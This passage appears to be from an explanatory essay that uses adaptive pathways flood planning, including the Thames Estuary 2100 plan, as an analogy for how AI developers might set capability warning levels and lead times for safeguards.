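Planners begin by identifying the conditions under which each measure stops being good enough, such as the sea level at which a dike no longer protects the land behind it. Haasnoot and colleagues call this an adaptation tipping point. The sea reaches that level on different dates in different scenarios, but the level itself stays the same. The planners then draw the possible sequences of measures, somewhat like a metro map with places to change lines, and look for early choices that would rule out useful later ones.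 They also decide what to monitor and which readings should prompt them to prepare the next measure or switch to it.

The decision point must come early enough before the tipping point to leave time for construction. Suppose a sea wall will be too low once the water has risen another 60 centimetres, and replacing it takes 20 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during construction, so the planners must decide by the time it has risen 50 centimetres. At 15 millimetres a year, they must decide by the time it has risen 30 centimetres. They need to measure the current level and estimate roughly how fast it will rise while they build, but they do not have to predict the sea level in 2100.

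The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published by England's Environment Agency in 2012, uses this approach to protect London and the land along the estuary from flooding. The Thames Barrier came into use in the early 1980s, about 30 years after the 1953 flood that led to its construction. Its engineers designed it to give enough protection until 2030, but later studies found it could do so until about 2070. If London had committed in the 1990s to replacing the barrier by 2030, it would have paid for a new one decades before it needed one.

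The plan instead gives the agency a sequence of steps. The agency maintains and raises existing defences, sets aside land that future defences may need, and leaves the choice of a long-term option for later. The options include upgrading the present barrier and building a new one further downstream. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. The original plan expected a decision on the long-term option around 2050, so that the new defences could be ready around 2070. In 2023, while there was still plenty of time to act, the agency brought that decision forward to 2040 and the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

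### What carries over to AI

A developer could choose its decision points in the same way, by setting a warning level below the dangerous one. Time horizons grow exponentially, so the warning level is a fraction of the dangerous level. With a 6-month lead time, work should start when the horizon reaches about a quarter of the dangerous level if it doubles every 89 days, or a little over half if it doubles every seven months. With a 24-month lead time, the warning level is about a three-hundredth of the dangerous level at the faster pace and an eleventh at the slower one. A model that far below the dangerous level will look harmless, so a company may find it hard to justify expensive preparations.

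Anthropic's prototype of a highly secure research environment is also an equivalent of setting aside land. The prototype does not protect the company's models against state hackers, but Anthropic used it to find out which systems would take longest to change and which controls it would need. Work like this is fairly cheap and shortens the time needed to strengthen security later. It remains useful even if the dangerous capability arrives late, because the company will have learned what stronger security would cost.

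Speed is the biggest difference. The Environment Agency moved a decision forward by ten years and still had 17 years to prepare for it. In AI, a single new estimate can show that there is no longer enough time to prepare. When AISI lowered its doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, the projected time to a tenfold rise fell from about 27 months to 16. A safeguard that was needed by that threshold and took 24 months to build would have gone from nearly three months early to about eight months late.

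AI capability is also harder to measure than sea level. Tide gauges have recorded the height of the Thames for generations, and they still work when the tide is higher. METR's tests become unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, and a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it. AI researchers also disagree about which level of capability is dangerous, whereas flood planners can find the dangerous water level by measuring the height of a wall. Lead times are harder to estimate too, because engineers know how to build a barrier but an AI developer may need a safeguard that nobody has invented, and can then only guess how long it will take.

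Unlike a flood agency, which cannot slow the sea, an AI developer can slow its own progress while it finishes a safeguard, and can move staff to the work to finish it sooner. Anthropic did both when it delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks and moved engineers to security and monitoring. But at the fastest pace in the example, the 24-month safeguard is about 14 months late, so a six-week delay would recover only a tenth of the shortfall. If competitors kept going, their models could also cross the threshold while Anthropic waited.
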